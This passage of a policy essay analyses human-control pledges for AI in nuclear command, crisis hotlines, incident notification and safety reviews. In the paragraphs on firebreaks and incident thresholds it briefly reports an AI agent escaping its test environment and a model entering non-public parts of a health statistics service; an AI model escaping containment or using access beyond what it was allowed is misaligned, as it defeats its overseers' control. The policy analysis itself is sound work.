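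The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained (RSIS, 2026).

These votes are a poor guide to what governments think about human control. Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand that closely resembles their own promise, and China abstained a year after the Lima statement. The American delegation said that a companion resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American vote on nuclear command was consistent with that view. Some governments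 may have objected more to the General Assembly setting rules for nuclear forces than to the rule itself.

The United States and Russia both restated their positions for the 2026 NPT review conference. In its report, the United States promises to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the President's decisions. A president who opposes global rules on AI kept his predecessor's commitment, which is modest evidence that such promises last. But the 2022 commitment required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions, and the 2026 version omits that phrase, so one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The drafters may simply have shortened the sentence, but a rival could reasonably ask whether they meant to weaken the commitment.

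The Russian report is a bigger change, because Su and colleagues had found no clear official Russian position as recently as October 2025. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces had said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which left open the possibility of doing so later. The new report says that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field and calls this approach "an immutable constant", but it does not specify which steps a person must control.

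Xi used broader wording at the White House on 24 September, calling for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's account of the talks also says the two countries can continue their dialogue on AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Xi's phrase is about AI in general, so it is of little use for judging whether a particular warning system complies.

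Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The only detailed description of what they agreed about military AI comes from a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much narrower category. He did not mention nuclear weapons, and "involved" is weaker than "in control". Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

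| State | Clearest public commitment | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the President's decisions (2022, restated 2026) | Against |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement for all critical actions (2022) | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
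| Pakistan | Endorsed the REAIM blueprint (2024) | Abstained |
| India | None that mentions AI | Abstained |
| Israel | None | Against |
| North Korea | None | Against |

India comes closest to an implied commitment. Since 2003 it has said publicly that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority may authorise nuclear use. Retired Indian officers and analysts have urged the government to go further and renounce autonomous launch by AI. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so they do not take part in the conferences where other states have made their pledges. Israel could also hardly promise human control of weapons it does not admit to having. Su and colleagues also suspect that some governments avoid commitments because they hope AI will give them a strategic advantage.

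### What "human control" covers

Governments use the phrase "human control" without saying what kind of control they mean. They could mean a human in the loop, or only a human "on the loop", where the system acts unless a person stops it. Definitions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also vary. Su and colleagues say that in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, whereas the American definition includes infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and managing forces. Two governments could therefore accept the General Assembly's wording and apply it to different equipment.

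The path from a sensor to a launch has five steps, and a person can lose control in a different way at each.

Early-warning sensors may produce more data than any crew could read, so software has to discard some of it. An officer can check every alarm the software raises, but nobody checks the events it filters out. The 2022 wording covers this filtering if it is an "action critical to informing" the decision, and the government that runs the software judges whether it is. The Lima statement does not cover filtering.

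**Assessment.** A commander then judges whether an attack is likely. If a single AI model combined the satellite and radar data before the commander saw them, a fault in the model could corrupt both. The commander would still make the assessment, but without the independent check that two kinds of sensor are meant to provide.

Kimball warns that leaders with little time could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. The President would still make the final decision, but the software would already have narrowed the choice by leaving out other options. Much of the work of preparing options happens in peacetime, when Strategic Command nominates and selects targets. It is unclear whether AI that helped draw up a war plan years before a crisis would count as "informing" the eventual decision.

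Every nuclear pledge covers **authorisation**, the step that governments have least reason to automate. But there is a loophole, because a leader can decide in advance. An order to launch if the capital is destroyed would be a human decision, even if a machine later judged that the condition had been met. The Lima statement does not clearly exclude such an order.

After a leader decides to use nuclear weapons, someone or something has to authenticate the order, send it and launch the weapons. The American law of 2024 is clearest on these steps because it requires positive human actions. Read literally, the Lima statement would allow machines to do all of them.

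| Commitment | Warning, assessment and options | Authorisation | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-power paper and US review (2022), REAIM blueprint (2024) | Critical actions only | Yes | Critical actions only |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | No | Yes | No |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | Yes, without saying how | Yes | Yes, without saying how |
| Russian report (2026) | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
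| Xi's wording (September 2026) | Only as part of AI in general | Only as part of AI in general | Only as part of AI in general |
| Bessent's account (November 2026) | Unclear | Involvement in "major" actions | Involvement in "major" actions |

A person could approve every step and still rely on information that software has filtered. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 1,000 ambiguous events. If an officer can examine the original sensor data and rejects nine out of ten false reports, 1 event in 10,000 will produce a false alarm that gets past the officer. If the officer sees only the software's summary and rejects one in five, the figure rises to 8 in 10,000, even though a human reviews the reports in both cases.

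Adding people may not help if they all rely on the same summary. Three officers who checked independently, each rejecting nine false reports in ten, would let through only 1 event in a million. With a shared summary, the second and third would tend to repeat the first one's mistake, and the figure could stay close to 8 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside government knows the real ones.

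During a false alarm from the Soviet Union's Oko system in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, provided a useful human check because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from the machine. He judged the warning to be false partly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles than the few the system reported. An officer who also relied on AI for the wider intelligence picture might not have an independent reason to doubt a warning.

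In his September remarks in Washington, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. His 2025 article explains that this could happen through systems outside NC3. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for a conventional operation, and the summary might then enter nuclear planning without a label. For conventional systems, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, a lower standard than a human in the loop. Information could therefore enter the nuclear chain from a system that the nuclear pledge does not cover.

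Admiral Correll's testimony in March 2026 makes this more pressing. Kimball quotes him as saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and help it to interpret "vast data streams". This is firmer evidence of present use than General Cotton's "will use" a year earlier. Correll did not say whether the data include missile warnings, and the command also does other work. Still, AI may already help inform American nuclear decisions, and the pledge sets no limit on that role.

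The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests, as a minimum standard, that decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time may be the hardest condition to meet. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict, the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. That judgement would be hard even without AI, and nobody could properly question an AI system's reasoning in that time.

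### Making the pledge operational

In May, CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm the commitment to human control and move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September, contains proposals that such experts could discuss. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote it, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Jiang wants red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the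 other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure.

A shared definition would be an improvement, but the Pentagon prefers the term "human judgement" and has largely avoided "control" in talks on autonomous weapons. A definition precise enough to expose a breach might also require each side to describe who checks what in its command centres. Sisson's rule is weakened by the fact that a victim might be unable to tell whether a person or a program had started an attack. The rule also would not ban human-ordered attacks on nuclear command, which raises a concern similar to the non-nuclear states' complaint about legitimacy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

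Shanahan focuses on how well leaders understand their own information. He wants officials to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in neighbouring systems could affect nuclear decisions. He would accept prohibitions where the combined effects look too dangerous. A government could do all this alone, without trusting a rival. But the US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many others feed into them, so the study would be very large and soon out of date. Disclosures may also lose their value if almost every assessment includes one. The measures would give a rival little reassurance, because Washington would be very unlikely to publish a study showing where AI could mislead American leaders.

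*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial by Kimball, says keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. It proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment by the major nuclear powers, accompanied by technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball gave two examples in his July speech. AI that assists early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans or revise them during a war. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly on the AI in their command systems to an international group of experts.

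A recent incident supports the case for physical barriers. The European Leadership Network reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment this year and reached outside systems. It says the incident shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though not that a language model could break into nuclear command. A firebreak gives less protection against bad information, because a President convinced by false warning data could still order a launch. The ban on AI in targeting would address more of that problem, but it would also rule out one of the main uses analysts expect for AI in nuclear forces, and a rival could not easily see whether a planning office obeyed it. Regular reports would face the transparency–security trade-off as soon as they went beyond generalities.

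Su and colleagues propose starting with an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so most states would have little to give up. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its autonomous bomber conventional. The ban would be easier to monitor than a limit on warning software, because an uncrewed aircraft or torpedo is a physical object.

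Drafting the ban would still be hard. Cruise missiles already fly themselves to their targets after a person launches them, so negotiators would have to define an autonomous weapon. Russia would have to abandon Poseidon or argue that it falls outside the definition. Covering every dual-capable platform would restrict drones that air forces want for conventional missions, while a narrower ban would be easy to evade. A ban on delivery systems also would not change how information is filtered before it reaches the command centre.

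The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a treaty to ban the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that states use to command and launch their nuclear weapons. An assembly of more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted the declaration in July. The treaty would cover more than the final decision, which the declaration separately says an automated system should never make. But the word "reckless" leaves open what integration would be prohibited, and every government will say that its own is careful. The European Leadership Network thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but expects negotiations to take time, and suggests that states exchange their national principles on human control in the meantime.

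None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the General Assembly's non-binding resolution, so a binding treaty with a similar aim has poor prospects for now. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, stresses that international restrictions on AI would be hard to verify and recommends self-imposed limits to manage the risks. Rivals might not believe that a government was observing such limits, but the limits could still protect it from its own faulty software.

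## Hotlines, notifications and incident reports

A government that sees its rival's bombers start their engines in the middle of the night needs to know why, and a pledge of human control is little help with that. The rival can send an explanation without describing any system, because it only has to explain a single event that the other government has probably already noticed. For example, the message "We raised our alert because of a false alarm" does not reveal the sensor, the software or the level of evidence that set off the alarm.

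Hotlines, notifications and incident reports suit secret programmes better than declarations do. A hotline is a direct channel between governments. A notification is a message that governments have agreed to send, often before an event, and an incident report explains afterwards what went wrong. A government can disclose a single false alarm with relatively little risk, but a long series of reports is riskier.

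### Cold War and cyber precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link the following June. It carried text, despite the popular image of a red telephone. The agreement specified the route and the equipment, but only later agreements listed events that called for a message.

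| Agreement | What the parties notify | Who sends it | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Anything urgent | Heads of government | At once |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems; signs of interference with those systems | Governments, over the hotline if urgent | Immediately |
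| US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement, 1972 | Actions that endanger ships or aircraft; collisions and other incidents | Navies, through radio warnings to mariners and naval attachés | Usually three to five days before a dangerous activity |
| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of a long-range missile test | Nuclear risk reduction centres, which both governments staff around the clock | At least 24 hours before |
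| US–Russian cyber link, 2013 | Technical data on malicious software; questions about serious cyber incidents | Computer emergency teams, the same centres, and senior officials by telephone | No general deadline |

The 1971 agreement comes closest to what is needed for nuclear AI because it already covers missile-warning systems. Its provisions on those systems deal with objects they detect and with outside interference, so a state whose own software had made a mistake could argue that neither applied, although a vaguer clause on "unexplained nuclear incidents" might. China is also not a party to the agreement.

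The record of these agreements is mixed. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The message was a nearly ideal notification because it explained a movement that Soviet forces might have misread. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance.

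The naval agreement has the strongest numerical evidence of success. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The decline can't be credited to notification alone, because the agreement also set rules of behaviour and had the two navies meet every year. The launch agreement has lasted well. Russia said it would keep sending launch notices even after it suspended New START in 2023, presumably because neither side wants the other to mistake its missile tests for an attack. There is less evidence that the cyber link has worked. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, but there is no public evidence that the message changed what Russia did.

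In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays. Fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Washington does not seem to have sent Moscow an explanation at the time, despite the 1971 agreement. Brezhnev complained to President Carter five days later, and the United States rejected his complaint.

The United States has often had difficulty getting Chinese officials to answer its calls in a crisis. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The equipment worked both times, but Chinese officers may have lacked authority to speak before their leaders had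 settled on a position. Some Chinese strategists also think that crisis channels encourage American forces to take risks near China. Some calls have gone through. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an attack, and told him that none was coming.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

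The United States and China held their first formal AI talks in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes those talks as more a preparatory step than an agreement. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not decided who would attend and that China wanted technical rather than political talks.

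The incident channel began as an American proposal. At a September meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, American officials suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

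Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that week, and each government then published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In the American text, the countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", places the next exchange "in November 2026" and refers to "AI incidents".

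The different names could matter. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but that the Chinese text does not use it. Trump uses the term to mean AI in general. Its older meaning is a system far more capable than any person, which would exclude a program that sorts infrared satellite data.

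Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It illustrates the gap with OpenAI's statement that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The September texts do not indicate whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about that, let alone about a fault in a secret military system.

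Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, saw the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"), it wrote that the governments should settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It gave runaway and escaped models as examples and did not mention nuclear forces. It also argued that without reports, nobody can build up a record of cases and learn from it how the risks develop.

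It is also uncertain which institution would be responsible. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A military channel would probably be better for a false nuclear alarm, since the duty officers on a trade ministry's line might not know whom to alert.

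*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, which suggests that it was not yet working. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue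 or announced that the channel was open.

Lonergan classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures because they would not restrain either country's AI. She uses the Cold War as a guide to their prospects but says that today's politics and the nature of AI bring new challenges and opportunities. The channel is still at an early stage compared with the Cold War agreements. Like the 1963 hotline, it has no list of events, but the hotline agreement at least specified the cables and machines. The 1971 agreement named events that both sides could recognise, and the 1988 agreement set a deadline for notification.

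Some of this will be harder to copy for AI. A missile launch is an act of state that a rival can usually detect, but an AI incident may begin inside a company that does not tell its own government for days. Lonergan also notes that China views AI risks partly in terms of regime and Communist Party security. Beijing might therefore take seriously an incident that Washington would not think to report, such as a model that spread political material.

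The US government has also limited its ambitions for dialogue. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A rule that each side reports its own false alarms should be compatible with that position, because it would create no international body and give nobody else a say over American AI.

### Designing a notification

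States setting up a channel for AI incidents must first decide what should trigger a message. A change that the rival might notice, such as a rise in the readiness of nuclear forces, whatever the cause, is a better trigger than "a malfunction of an AI system". The malfunction trigger would require the parties to define AI, and engineers would have to diagnose the fault before anyone could send a message. It would also reveal that the state uses AI in its warning systems. A trigger based on noticeable changes would leave out near misses that never affected the forces, but a rival that saw nothing is unlikely to panic.

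American records from the Cold War can help set the threshold for reporting. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that over eighteen months, operators had held about 3,700 routine conferences on signals from the warning system, 147 to evaluate a possible threat, and four more serious ones that brought in senior commanders. A duty to report every signal would have produced about seven messages a day, and a duty to report every possible threat about two a week. Recipients would have learned to ignore messages at either rate. Reporting only the most serious cases would have produced one message every four or five months, which seems about right.

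The first message should cover the event, the sender's current judgement of it, what the sender's forces are doing and when the next message will come. It should leave out the cause unless the sender already knows it and can disclose it safely.

The sender should be a duty officer with authority to act at once. In the United States, the facts may fall under both military secrecy rules and the Atomic Energy Act, and officials could not clear a new text in minutes. But they could approve a form in advance, with blanks for times and types of force. If the rival has already translated the form, its officers can read the message as soon as it arrives.

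It also matters who receives a notification. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Notifications should therefore go to a centre whose staff are on duty day and night and can speak directly to the people watching the warning screens. The staff should confirm that they have passed the message on.

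Ten minutes from the change in readiness is a reasonable limit for the first message, because a missile could land within half an hour. A state can meet this limit only if it can send the message before finding the cause. A second message within about an hour should confirm that forces have stood down. After a month, the sender could give the general type of cause, such as equipment, software, human error or interference. The recipient should be able to ask questions, but the sender should be free to decline any about how the system works.

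### A false alarm, minute by minute

In a hypothetical case, state A uses an AI program to merge infrared data from its warning satellites. The first part of the case resembles the American false alarm of 1979.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:04 | Part of an old rocket falls back through the atmosphere. A's program rates it as a probable missile launch by state B. |
| 02:07 | A's commanders raise the alert, and bomber crews at two bases start their engines. |
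| 02:12 | A's radars find no missile. The commanders judge the alarm false and cancel the alert. |
| 02:14 | B's analysts notice the bombers and wake their own commanders. |
| 02:16 | A sends its first message. |
| 02:55 | The last bomber shuts down its engines. |
| 03:05 | A confirms that its bombers are back to normal readiness. |

The message at 02:16 might read:

> Shortly after 02:00 UTC we raised the readiness of some bombers because of a false alarm. We have cancelled the order. We are not preparing to attack you, and we do not believe that you are attacking us. All bomber engines will be off by 03:00. We will send another message by 03:10. Our duty officer is available on this link.

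B fears that A is planning an attack, and also that A wrongly believes it is under attack and is about to retaliate. A statement of peaceful intent addresses only the first fear, so A also has to say that it no longer believes the alarm. B can check the promise about the engines with its own satellites.

The message does not mention AI, the type of sensor, the falling rocket, the level of evidence that raised the alarm or the radar's part in correcting it. None of these would help B decide what to do in the next hour. The message also gives no time for the first signal. If it gave "02:04", B's engineers could look up what was in the sky then and work out what A's program had misread. "Shortly after 02:00" makes this a little harder, though B can still search the few minutes before the engines started.

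A month later, A might add that a software error had caused the alarm, that it had found no sign of interference, and that it now required confirmation from a second kind of sensor before readiness could rise. The new requirement would reassure B about future alarms, but B would also learn that one kind of sensor had been enough before. A can risk disclosing this once it has made the change.

### How notification can fail

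B may suspect a trick, since a state preparing a surprise attack would also want its victim to believe the alarm was false. The message alone is weak evidence, like an official denial, and might lower B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to only about 4. Whether the engines stop on time is stronger evidence. Suppose that an honest state would switch them off on time in 90 per cent of cases and an attacker in only 10 per cent. If the engines stop by 03:00, B's estimate falls to about 0.5 per cent, but if they don't, it rises to about 27 per cent. A should therefore promise only what it is sure its crews can do, and ask for any extra time before the deadline passes.

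A government that deceives its rival once over a crisis channel should expect the rival to doubt its next message reporting a false alarm. When Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said on television that this was false.

A high threshold can also let incidents go unreported. The 1971 agreement requires notice of strange objects or interference only if they "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The state with the embarrassing fault judges that risk itself, and may well decide it was too small to report. An agreement can also fail to cover the weapon involved. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries' agreement on notifying missile tests covered only ballistic missiles, and although their military headquarters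 had a hotline, India did not explain the incident publicly until two days later. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to notify, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. A trigger tied to visible changes in readiness leaves less to the sender's discretion.

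Sometimes the sender will not understand the incident in time. In June 1980 American warning displays again showed missiles that did not exist. Engineers left the equipment as it was to see whether the fault would recur, and it did three days later. They traced it to a faulty computer chip. If a neural network misclassifies an unfamiliar event, there may be no broken part to find, and its engineers might need weeks to explain the error, if they ever could. Lacking an explanation is tolerable if A already knows from its radars that the alarm is false, but dangerous if A is still unsure. In that case A can honestly say only that it has seen a warning, is checking it and has ordered no attack. That message might still be worth sending, because B knows whether it has launched anything and can reply, though A would have to decide whether to believe the reply.

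Governments also cut channels to punish each other. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States. They resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. An AI channel inside trade diplomacy is also exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips. Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. The meeting went ahead, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the countries' fragile détente. The Washington–Moscow links may offer a partial remedy, because their duty staff test the lines constantly and treat most notices as routine, so the service does not depend on each summit going well. China and the United States could keep a duty line separate from their dialogues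 and agree in advance that suspending talks would not affect it, though neither could force the other to answer.

The last danger is that reports gradually expose a weakness. Suppose B tracks 20 kinds of event in the sky, each of which happens to be present in one out of five short periods. If falling rockets cause all of A's false alarms, the first alarm would let B narrow the possible causes to falling rockets and about four other kinds of event. After a second alarm, fewer than one of the others would remain on average, and after a third B could be fairly sure of the cause. B might then know how to set off a false alarm, or how to disguise a real attack as a familiar error. Vague wording in the reports would not prevent this if B could work out when the alerts happened by watching A's forces. A's best protection is to correct the fault after the first alarm, before B can compare that alarm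 with another.

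## Safety reviews and shared test standards

A government can test a warning system for faults in private, before one causes a false alarm, and later tell a rival who ran the tests, what counted as a failure, and which officials had to approve the system. It can do this without showing the rival the system. The rival learns less than it would from an inspection, because careful rules for testing do not prove that the tests were done carefully. But such rules are harder to fake than a pledge of human control, since they name offices and procedures that legislators and the government's own staff can check.

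### Reviews by cleared officials

Only people with the right clearances can examine a classified system, so the first check has to come from inside the state. The most thorough kind is a nuclear fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on how well a state guards its weapons and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

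The United States held an independent nuclear safety review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Navy later fitted coded controls to its missile submarines, which until then had relied on crew procedures to prevent an unauthorised launch. Congress ordered another independent review in the defence act for 2022, this time covering nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems. Rivals can read the mandate for such a review, but governments classify most of the findings.

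Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. A neural network may pass every test and later fail because something appears in the sky that no tester anticipated. A review panel would need expertise in both advanced AI and nuclear operations, but the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. AI engineers with nuclear clearances are presumably rare.

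About 30 specialists at a February 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They wanted officials to ask whether a change in doctrine or a simpler upgrade would give leaders the same extra time at less risk. A year later, participants in a second roundtable still saw "significant space" for policy intervention, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

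A policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a standard assessment to fill the gap. Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The assessors could:

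- measure how often a model confidently produces false content, using data like those it would meet in service
- put the system in front of operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and see whether they defer to it too readily
- attack the system with known methods, and watch how both the software and its operators respond

The memo would also give DARPA and the digital office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Pentagon and the Energy Department approve requirements and trade-offs.

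The plan has two weaknesses. Strategic Command would help write the test, help run it and then use whatever passed, so the assessment would not be independent. The plan's emphasis on false content also suits language models, but the 2025 workshop described the AI in American early warning as mostly rule-based. For a program that sorts infrared data, the rates of false alarms and missed launches matter much more.

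*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. In its foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner report agreement that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

Legislators can apply some outside pressure. For more than a decade, the Pentagon and the Energy Department have had to send Congress a ten-year plan for nuclear forces each year, including command and control. Congress could ask for a chapter listing the functions in which the military uses AI, with the details in a classified annex. Committees could then compare the chapters from year to year and withhold money from any system that had not completed its tests. This would not cover programmes so secret that only a handful of members may be told about them, and neither Russia nor China has a comparably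 independent legislature.

### What a rival can learn from a summary

Suppose a government publishes this summary: "Independent experts with full access reviewed the machine learning in our warning and decision-support systems. They required changes to some systems before approving them. The changes are complete, and the next review will begin within two years."

A rival would learn that machine learning is used in at least one of these functions, that someone outside the programme has examined it, and that the government is willing to delay a system. It would not learn which sensor is involved or what went wrong. Admitting faults makes the summary more believable, since a government that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to mention them. The government should publish the summary only after the repairs, or the rival will know that weaknesses remain.

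Even a count of systems can reveal sensitive information. If the government reported eleven systems one year and twelve the next, and its budget showed one new satellite ground station, the rival could guess where the twelfth was. Standard wording that omits the number would avoid this but would be somewhat less credible.

States can publish a good deal about how they test weapons without revealing the results. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction from June 2020 that was released under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction sets out how the armed services test nuclear weapon systems and derive two planning figures, the weapon's reliability and the radius within which half the warheads should land. It also treats NC3 as something to test, with a reliability figure for command procedures. A rival would learn from an equivalent instruction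 for AI that testers had to measure false alarms, for instance, but not how many they found.

### The coded lock

The best-known case of a nuclear safety idea passing between enemies is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from going off until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with few American guards. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, talked about the locks at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan, apparently hoping that Moscow would take note, since the United States would also be safer if no Soviet officer could fire a weapon without authority.

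According to the public record, American officials told the Soviets about the idea of the lock and that they thought it worth buying. There is no good public evidence that they also handed over hardware or circuit designs, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of Washington giving safety technology to its enemy. Soviet engineers developed their own locking devices, and the Soviet Union also controlled its warheads in other ways, such as storing many of them apart from the missiles and aircraft. How much the American disclosure contributed is unknown.

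Sharing the idea was enough in 1962 because the early lock was simple to describe, and knowing that it exists does not help anyone open it. Later versions sit deeper inside the warhead, so explaining them properly means explaining part of the weapon. When Chinese weapons scientists sought help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American device might contain a hidden off switch.

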